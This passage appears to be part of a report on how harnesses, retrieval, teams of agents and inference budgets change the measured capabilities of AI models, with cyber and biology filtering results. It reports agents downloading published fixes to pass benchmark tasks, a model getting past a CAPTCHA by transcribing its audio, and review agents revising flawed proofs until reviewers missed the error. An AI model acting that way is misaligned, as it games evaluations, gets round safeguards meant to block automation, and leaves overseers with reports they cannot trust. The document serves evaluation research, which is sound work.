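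The choice of harness still matters for frontier models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, moving from OpenHands to a lean harness called PI cut Claude Opus 5's score from 57.1% to 30.2% and raised GPT-6 Astra's from 49.2% to 60.3%. Someone choosing between the two models would therefore pick Claude if they tested in OpenHands, but would pick GPT, by a 30-point margin, if they tested in PI. Models did not always score highest in their own vendor's harness. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of the study's three benchmarks, while Codex was never Astra's best.

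### Reruns as a control

An agent's score varies even when nothing changes, because the model draws its responses at random. In a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to remove most of the randomness. A harness comparison with one run per model-harness pairing can't separate this variation from any real effect.

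Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* is the most careful attempt to separate the harness's effect from the model's. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed. One task set was the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where they expected the harness to matter most. They also ran four of the models on 445 scorable tasks from the rest of the benchmark, enough to put limits on small differences.

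No harness was consistently best across the models. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three harnesses was best for two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for best on the remaining model. The largest difference between any two harnesses' averages across all seven models was 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce.

On the larger set, comparing three pairs of harnesses for each of four models gave twelve differences. For eight of them, the 90% confidence interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models. Claude Code is a full commercial product and mini-SWE-agent is a minimal harness, but averaged over the four models they differed by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

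Liu and Han also counted *flips*, tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, swapping the harness also flipped 13%, and swapping the model flipped 26%. If a harness could reliably solve tasks that its rivals could not, it should have been the one to pass those tasks again in a second run. Two harnesses had different outcomes in both runs on 12 tasks. The same harness passed both times on 5 of them, and the passing harness changed on the other 7. When Liu and Han compared two models instead, the same model passed both times on 10 of 15 such tasks.

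The flips also explain why small tests mislead. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagree on about six of them. The other 39 have the same outcome in both runs, so they give no information about which harness is better. Suppose all six favour one harness. If each were really a coin toss, the chance of a split that one-sided in either direction would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03,$$

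which is just below the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. With five tasks it would be 0.06 and miss. Six tasks out of 45 is a difference of 13 points, and Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect such a difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

A single run can mislead even on the larger set. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

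Some effects survived, such as OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 14 points on the hard tasks, passing 27 of 45 in both runs while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with that model. So an advantage measured with one model may reverse with another, and it may disappear on easier tasks.

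Liu and Han found much the same outside bug fixing, although they used only one model. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

The harness had a clearer effect on cost, hence the paper's subtitle, *Tokens, Mostly*. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. For GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain. But a lighter harness isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because each step resends the growing history, it used more tokens overall in mini-SWE-agent.

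### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the studies that give a range within each model. It covers Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4 and Liu and Han's results on the larger task set.

| Study | Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per pairing | Gap between a model's best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 100 bug fixes | 3 | 2 | 8.5–13.0 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 274 workplace tasks | 7 | 1 | 5.0–9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth |
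| Liu, Luo and colleagues | 420 office tasks | 5 | 1 | 3.5–15.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 63 command-line tasks | 4 | 1 | 6.3–27.0 |
| Liu and Han | 445 bug fixes | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.8–9.2 |

Chance accounts for part of the difference between the rows. The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of harnesses, even if all are equally good, because more scores make extreme results more likely. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the rerun study on SWE-bench Verified, and the errors follow a bell curve. The scores of three identical harnesses would then span about 2.5 points on average, those of five about 3.5, and those of seven about 4. With fewer tasks, the errors would be larger. The smallest gaps in the table are therefore close to what reruns alone could produce, but the gaps of 27 and 39 points are far larger.

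Many of the largest gaps seem to come from a harness that is poorly suited to the task or the model. In the study by Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B in Goose kept requesting a file-reading tool that Goose did not offer. The other models read text files through the command line instead. Without Goose and Nanobot, the two harnesses where Qwen did worst, its gap shrinks from 39.2 points to 6.8. HAL Generalist may be a similar case, since it is a general-purpose harness and was compared with SWE-Agent, which was designed for fixing repositories.

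Scores can depend even more on the adapter, the code that passes a benchmark's tasks to the harness and collects its answers. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), where one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A low score with a poor adapter is therefore very weak evidence about the harness, and even weaker evidence about the model.

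Li and colleagues read matched runs to see where PI and OpenHands lost tasks. PI's command line has no default time limit, so if a command never returns, the model receives nothing and the run stalls until the deadline. This happened in 34 runs on two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra was partly protected because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, and this rule stopped 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit request. Kimi K3 avoided this error in openJiuwen, another of the four harnesses, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

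Of Kimi K3's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, 25 ended when the connection to the model's provider broke, and the study scored them as failures. That choice is defensible, since a sturdier harness might have recovered, but it means some of the gap reflects how reliable the connection was.

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Fail*, offer a way to tell such breakdowns from ordinary wrong answers. Their *valid completion rate* (VCR) is the share of attempts that end normally and deliver something the test can grade, right or wrong. Write $U = 1$ for such an attempt and $S$ for its score. The average credit earned through valid attempts is then

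$$J = \text{VCR} \times \mathbb{E}[S \mid U = 1],$$

where the last term is the average score among valid attempts. A harness in which half the runs crash can have the same $J$ as one in which every run finishes and half the answers are wrong. The remedies are quite different, however. Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose harnesses on six benchmarks and found that task scores and valid completion sometimes favoured different pairings.

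The experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues had no such accidents, but it deliberately started from a weak baseline that left out features most products have. Each run also had to finish within 50 steps, so wasted steps did more harm than they would in a longer run. The 8.5 to 13.0 points are a fair estimate of what those features add under a tight step limit. They don't contradict Liu and Han, who compared three finished products and allowed much longer runs. Mini-SWE-agent is also minimal, which suggests that a simple harness can do well if it has enough steps and a large enough context window.

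Internet access can also distort results. When Liu and Han first let agents browse, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. Without that precaution, a comparison could favor the harness with the best search tool.

A model's age and strength only partly explain how much its score depends on the harness. In Yao and colleagues' results, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). But in the study by Li and colleagues, which included two of the strongest models available in September 2026, Claude's score fell by 27 points (17 of 63 tasks) and Astra's rose by 11 (7 tasks). If reruns flipped 13% of outcomes there, as they did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, about 8 tasks would change. Rerun noise is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's fall, but Astra's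 gain is much less certain. Li and colleagues did not measure rerun variation, so both figures will remain uncertain until someone repeats the runs.

### Is the model still the main constraint?

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work, is the best evidence for the sceptics, who hold that the base model limits what any harness can achieve. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

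Scores would be expected to range more widely across twelve models than across five harnesses, even if both mattered equally. If both sets were random draws from the same bell curve, the first range would be about 1.4 times the second. The actual ratio is 3.4, so the model affected scores more than the harness did, at least among those compared. The 4.9 points may overstate the harness's share, since most results came from single runs.

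Zhang, Xu and colleagues defend nearly the opposite view, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. For long tasks and models of similar strength, they argue, scores often vary as much with the harness as with the model, or more. They divide the variance of the scores $B(M, H)$, for model $M$ in harness $H$, into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = \operatorname{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big] + \operatorname{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big] + \text{interaction}.$$

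The model part measures how much the models differ after averaging over harnesses, and the harness part measures how much the harnesses differ after averaging over models. The interaction is the remaining variation, which comes from particular pairings of model and harness. In single-run studies, it also includes a good deal of chance variation.

Applying the formula to the scores published in two of the studies gives these shares, rounded to the nearest per cent:

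| Scores | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4, five models | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4, Claude and GPT only | 42% | 13% | 46% |

The first two rows show nearly opposite results, and the choice of models explains most of the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with similar scores, so differences between the models could explain little of the variance. The five models in the second row range from GPT-6 Astra, which passed at least 49% of the tasks in each of the four harnesses, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which never passed more than 9.5%. When only the two strongest models are included, the pairing of model and harness accounts for the largest share. Neither percentage applies to AI agents in general, because a researcher can raise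 the model's share by adding a weak model, or the harness's share by adding a bad harness.

Li and colleagues also used 99 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, where the choice of model did not clearly matter more than the choice of harness. Scores for a given model varied by 5.6 to 15.8 points across the four harnesses, and scores in a given harness varied by 8.1 to 14.7 points across the five models. Both sets of figures come from single runs on a modest number of tasks, so chance may account for much of the variation.

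The sceptics are right that no harness in these comparisons made a weak model perform like a frontier one on hard tasks. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 frontier models across seven harnesses on 85 professional engineering jobs, with three runs each, and the best pairing of model and harness averaged only 50.6%. For regulators who want to know who could build a system with a given dangerous ability, the strength of the available models is a good first guide.

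A safety report, by contrast, is supposed to tell readers what a particular model can do, so variation between harnesses matters even if variation between models is larger. A developer that had tested Claude Opus 5 only in PI would have reported about half the score the model reached in OpenHands. A competent developer would probably notice that commands were hanging and fix the problem. Liu and Han's results suggest that once a developer has a sound harness, replacing it with another finished product usually changes the score by a few points.

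### From coding scores to dangerous capabilities

Almost all this evidence concerns coding, command-line work and office tasks. None of these comparisons was designed to measure help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some findings probably carry over to hacking, because a hacking agent also works through a command line over many steps, and a hung command would stop it too. The effect on tasks that depend mainly on specialist knowledge is harder to guess, because they may involve few tool calls for a harness to mishandle.

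Benchmark scores also don't show changes in what an agent is willing to do. In one task from the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs from a website. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of them ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically tells the model to continue when a run stops without a completion marker, and it did so twice. Astra then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, got past it and finished the task for full marks. The continuation message is a general feature meant to rescue unfinished work, and it changed the outcome in this way on only one of the nine tasks where it appeared. But a tester who had used only the other two harnesses would have recorded that Astra leaves the CAPTCHA to the user.

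## Retrieval and data the developer did not have

A harness can also give a model information that it did not learn in training. Many assistants search the web, and company systems often search internal files as well. A test of what the model can recall may therefore be a poor measure of what its users can find out.

### From a question to an answer

*Retrieval* means finding text outside the model and adding it to the context before the model answers. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version with a Wikipedia search tool. The model either answers a question directly or writes a search query. A separate program, the retriever, compares the query with an index of passages and returns the few that match best. The harness inserts these into the context, and the model answers from them or declines.

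Their retriever used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by how well their words match the query. Other retrievers convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, so they can find relevant passages that use different words. In web search, a search engine acts as the retriever. Some harnesses search on every question instead of letting the model decide whether to search.

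*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measured how much a passage can help a model answer a question. It used small models called nanochat, whose entire training text is public, and selected questions whose answers appear in that text. The table gives the share that one model of each size answered correctly on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Model size (parameters) | Question only | With a passage from the training text | With the original Wikipedia passage |
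|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.4% | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| 1.9 billion | 11.4% | 46.5% | 67.2% |
| 2.2 billion | 16.7% | 51.2% | 72.1% |

The answers were in the two larger models' training data, but the models recalled fewer than one in five. Adding a good passage to the prompt more than tripled their scores. The smallest model could make little use of either passage, so retrieval depends on a model that can read well enough to use the passage. Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy, and even with the right passage, the models did better on questions whose answers had appeared in training.

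Adding retrieval takes little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 to use a web browser took about 0.01% of its original training compute and improved its answers to open-ended questions about as much as using 13 times the training compute would have. They also looked at a method that retrieves similar text while the model predicts the next word. They estimated that its benefit matched using 43 times the training compute on one dataset, but found almost no gain on two others.

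### Models that lack the knowledge

When a report states that a model lacks some kind of hazardous knowledge, the evidence often comes from *closed-book* tests, which give the model questions without any reference text. Such a claim should be most secure when the developer has filtered the subject out of the training data, so the model never learned it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They used a classifier to label individual tokens as medical, then either hid those tokens from the model or let the model read them without learning to predict them. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with little loss in other subjects. When they hid the tokens, the model predicted medical text only as well as an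 unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered information about biological threats out of training data. They removed documents that contained suspicious keywords, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents, while a milder version used a classifier to restore some of the harmless ones. The team tested the models on questions about facts that are related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder of two question formats, with no loss of general ability. They also withstood a far greater amount of hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training.

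O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the context. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made them fail even when the abstract contained the answer. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning on the subject with the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering can't stop a model from using harmful information in its context, and they recommend it as one of several defences.

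For this test, O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, and they gave the model the right abstract. The test therefore shows that filtered models can still read about the subject, but not that they could find the relevant papers or turn them into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the same tool without the model. That objection is good for single facts but weaker for work that requires combining many papers, which this test did not measure.

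A more thorough filter might also leave a model less able to use what it retrieves. Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote medical words but nearly always misused them, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A simple classifier using the models' internal states could distinguish medical text from other text, but it did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. Someone who understands so little of a subject would get little from a research paper on it, and the same may be true of these models.

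Cohen and colleagues found the opposite when they removed only names. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders in the training text and in the test questions and passages. Without passages, their models' factual recall was close to random. With retrieved passages, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 44.9% of a set of real search-engine questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary model of the same size and amount of training. These were small models, fine-tuned for each test, but the two studies together suggest that retrieval can supply missing facts more easily than missing concepts.

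A closed-book result is therefore evidence about recall, and it can't establish that a deployed system lacks the information. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a company that keeps its weights private could filter sensitive biology out of a model, put the material in a database, and connect the database only for trusted users. One model report would then cover two systems with very different abilities, one with the database and one without it.

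Scores on tests that supply documents also need careful interpretation. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that a correct answer may come from the documents, the model's stored knowledge or a guess. It proposes asking the same questions under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full documents, with retrieved passages, and with only the relevant evidence. If a system fails with retrieved passages but succeeds with only the relevant evidence, the weak point is the search. Someone could then make the system more capable by improving the index, without changing the model.

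### Looking up the published fix

Retrieval can also raise a score without making a system better at solving problems. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the real fixes are on GitHub. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access, then searched the tool requests from those runs. DeepSeek and Qwen agents had fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. In 152 of those attempts, the agent cited the task's issue number or the number of the proposed change that fixed it. The agent went on to edit a file in all but two of the 312. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts.

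The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts passed 96% of the time when the agent fetched the fix and 71% of the time when it never used the network. The agents chose when to search and may have searched more on some tasks than on others, so the 25-point gap does not cleanly measure what web access added. But copying a fix takes little of the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Whether the lookup should count depends on what the reader wants to know. A 96% pass rate is weak evidence of how the system would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet. But if the reader is worried about attackers reusing published attack code, finding and adapting existing work is part of the threat, and a test without web access would understate it.

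A report that gives the score should therefore state whether the network was open, which databases the agent could search, and whether they contained the answers. The low rate for Claude models suggests that having access doesn't mean an agent will use it, so the report should also list what the agents retrieved. Ideally, it would include scores with and without access.

### Restricted data and equipment

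Asset gain comes from resources that are not public, which web search cannot reach. The most worrying examples involve secrets. Goemans and colleagues add decryption keys, stealth technology and government-only cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) to the examples of undisclosed software flaws and non-public pathogen data. An organisation can let a model search restricted data, fine-tune the model on it, or connect the model to restricted equipment as a tool.

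Researchers can study this roughly by filtering training data, because they still have the removed data and can put it back. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average rank correlation between the two by 0.124, while predictions for other proteins barely changed. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses.

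Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, but a student who had the data could afford to restore even the largest.

The data may be much harder to get than the computation. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the test questions and documents they drew on, and expect truly hazardous data to be harder to assemble. An organisation that already holds such data would avoid most of this difficulty.

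But these experiments used public data. A developer can remove and restore viral proteins because it knows what they are, whereas it can't do this with a classified dataset it has never seen, and it may not know which abilities the data would improve. A public substitute can show how well the model absorbs that general kind of material, but it lacks the secret information, which may be what matters.

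As evidence that asset gain could be large, Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for specialised datasets that improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would. The cited figures are weak support for this. Davidson and colleagues list two gains equivalent to more than a 1,000-fold increase. One is InstructGPT's gain on following instructions. The other, above 2,000 on two maths benchmarks, came from combining fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text with a majority vote over many answers. For the cleaned text alone, they give a lower bound of 67 on maths and an estimate of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks. These figures show that well-chosen data can help a great deal on a narrow test, but none of the data was restricted, so they don't show how much classified material would help.

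The effect of equipment is even harder to express as a gain. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Boiko and colleagues that connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware. It searched the web, read the equipment's documentation, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances. A language model can't carry out a synthesis on its own, so there is no baseline score for comparison. A developer without a laboratory could test the written procedure, but not whether the system would detect and correct a failed reaction.

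### Testing with governments

Few actors hold restricted assets, so asset gain is a much narrower problem than web search, which changes what almost any user's system can do. Asset gain therefore gives little reason to impose a new duty on every company that builds on a model. The holders are also mostly governments, which already have their own experts and may gain less from a model than a novice would.

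Even a few holders of restricted data can matter a great deal if that data is a stock of undisclosed software flaws. Governments have also begun to use models in national security work. Goemans and colleagues cite Anthropic's models for US national security customers and OpenAI's partnership with the defence company Anduril. Restricted data can leak, too. Once someone publishes it, any system with a search tool can retrieve it, so a gain once limited to a few holders becomes widely available.

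Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on tests that include restricted assets or specially built harnesses. An authority could run such a test on its own premises, so the developer would never need to see the data. If the model proved much more capable with classified material, the authority could warn the developer before release, even if it could not explain why.

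Such a test would cover only one government's assets, so it would not show what another state could do with its own secrets or what a drug company could do with unpublished experimental results. Goemans and colleagues doubt that findings would generalise well even between restricted assets, because each is so particular. They suggest monitoring after release as another option, though a developer can't easily monitor a model on a classified network. The public would probably learn only that a test had taken place and roughly how it had gone.

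## Teams of agents and larger inference budgets

Anyone who can pay for tokens can let an agent work longer or put several agents on the same task. Adding agents usually increases the total number of tokens used as well. When a team beats a single agent, part of the improvement may therefore be an inference gain from using more tokens, and part may be a system gain from dividing and checking the work. A tester can reproduce an inference gain by raising the token budget, but would have to build a suitable team to reproduce a system gain.

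### How a team divides the work

*Orchestration* means starting several agents, giving each a task and combining their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent reads the question, plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window. It then starts three to five subagents at once, each with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search separately and send back condensed findings. If the findings have gaps, the lead agent can start more subagents. A final agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

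Each subagent has its own context window, so the team can read far more text than one agent could hold. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent reads a full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs.

Dividing the work can also waste effort. Early versions of the research system started as many as 50 subagents for a simple query. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by writing more detailed instructions on how to delegate and how much effort to spend on each kind of question.

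Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician has a stricter review stage. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a project coordinator that agrees on goals with a mathematician and then opens several *workstreams*, each with its own coordinator. Those coordinators start agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. A workstream can't mark its report as complete until every AI reviewer has approved it. If the reviewers never agree, the system labels the work unfinished and alerts the user. The harness runs on standard commercial Gemini models without any special training.

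The mathematician M. Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. One workstream tried to prove the statement and another tried to disprove it. The first result was a proof that a reviewer agent had marked as flawed, but Lackenby saw a clever strategy in it and knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. The review stage helped, but a human expert supplied the missing step.

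Review can also hide mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent unable to repair an argument sometimes kept revising it until the reviewers could no longer detect the error. They call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare.

### What coordination adds at an equal budget

In May 2026, the AI co-mathematician set a record on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level maths problems, by solving 23 of 48 (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19%, or about 9 problems. The 23 included three that no earlier system had solved, but the co-mathematician failed on two that others had solved. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work.

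The two scores come from very different conditions. Epoch's standard harness gives a model a Python interpreter and a hard limit on tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, including literature search, no token limit, and up to 48 hours per problem. One of its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google reasoning system. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system probably cost more to run than those tested before it. The 29-point gap is good evidence that a Gemini-based system could do much more than the model's own score suggested, but it doesn't show how much of it came from coordination.

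Anthropic's comparison has the same problem. On its internal research tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic found that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If those averages held in the tests, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

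A fair comparison would give the single agent and the team the same models, tools and total tokens, counting everything the coordinator and reviewers use. The single agent should be able to keep working until the budget runs out, with compaction if necessary. The comparison should also include several independent attempts by one agent, choosing among the answers by the same method the team uses. Otherwise a team may seem to benefit from coordination when it has only had more tries. The study should also report the tokens each system actually used, since an agent may stop well short of its limit.

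Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more closely in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave four models questions that require several linked facts and capped the tokens for intermediate reasoning. A single agent could use all of these tokens, while the agents in each of five team designs had to share them. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps and passed messages from one worker to the next. In the debate design, two agents answered and criticised each other, and in the ensemble design, a judge chose among independent answers. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

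| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models produced no useful reasoning in any design. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was clearly ahead, but at 10,000 its lead over debate and the ensemble was too small to matter. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. The single agent also used fewer tokens than any team.

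Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that one agent passes to another. If the messages come only from $C$, then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

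Real models don't use their context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela also tested how this affects the comparison. When they replaced 70% of the context tokens with random ones, the sequential team beat the single agent, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the noise. Their experiments used no tools. The theorem doesn't cover a subagent that searches the web, because the search brings back information that was never in $C$.

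Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents with tools. They ran nine models in one single-agent design and four team designs on six benchmarks, for 260 configurations. In the *centralised* design, an orchestrator directs the workers. In the *decentralised* design, the workers debate among themselves, and the *hybrid* design combines the two. In the *independent* design, the workers never communicate, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them. The table compares each benchmark's best and worst team designs with a single agent.

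| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information online | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | bug fixing | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so 80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis suited teams because agents could examine different kinds of evidence at the same time. PlanCraft tasks, by contrast, consist of a few steps that depend on each other. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted it. In a centralised team, one agent searched for the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary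 work.

Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but token use could still differ. The two coding benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little. The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. Those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, while the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

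They also suggest that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. With six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the success rate or the kind of task explains that pattern. Workbench also fits it poorly, because decentralised teams averaged 66.4% and single agents 62.9%. The kind of task seems a better guide to whether extra agents will help. A search for flaws across a large codebase should be easy to divide, while an intrusion in which each step depends on the last may not be. Neither study tested such tasks, though, and a safety tester could not infer the answer from a financial analysis benchmark.

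### How scores rise with the budget

Extra computation at the time of use did little for older models. Goemans and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind today's reasoning models, with making this extra computation much more effective. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A model's score can therefore be quite different at another inference budget.

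*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of larger inference budgets. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and their co-authors ran six models on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. The harness summarised old context when it grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only acknowledged the submission. The paper also draws on AISI's cyber tests.

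AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A low budget would then be a bigger problem in tests of hacking than in tests of much of biology, where a laboratory may need weeks to show whether an idea works.

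Budgets have a large effect on how far models get in AISI's *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks for testing whole attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in AISI's first tests of the model, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models kept making progress as their budgets rose towards 100 million tokens, and none finished the range with a budget below 30 million.

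AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Suppose a tester had stopped every run at 10 million tokens. On AISI's evidence, the tester would have recorded no completions. Now suppose a user can afford three attempts of 100 million tokens each. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

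$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 0.936,$$

or about 94%. For GPT-5.5, which completed 3 of 10 attempts, the same calculation gives 66%. Ten attempts are too few to fix either rate precisely, and on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Even so, a report based only on the 10-million-token runs would tell readers that the model could not complete the attack, when a user with thirty times the budget probably could.

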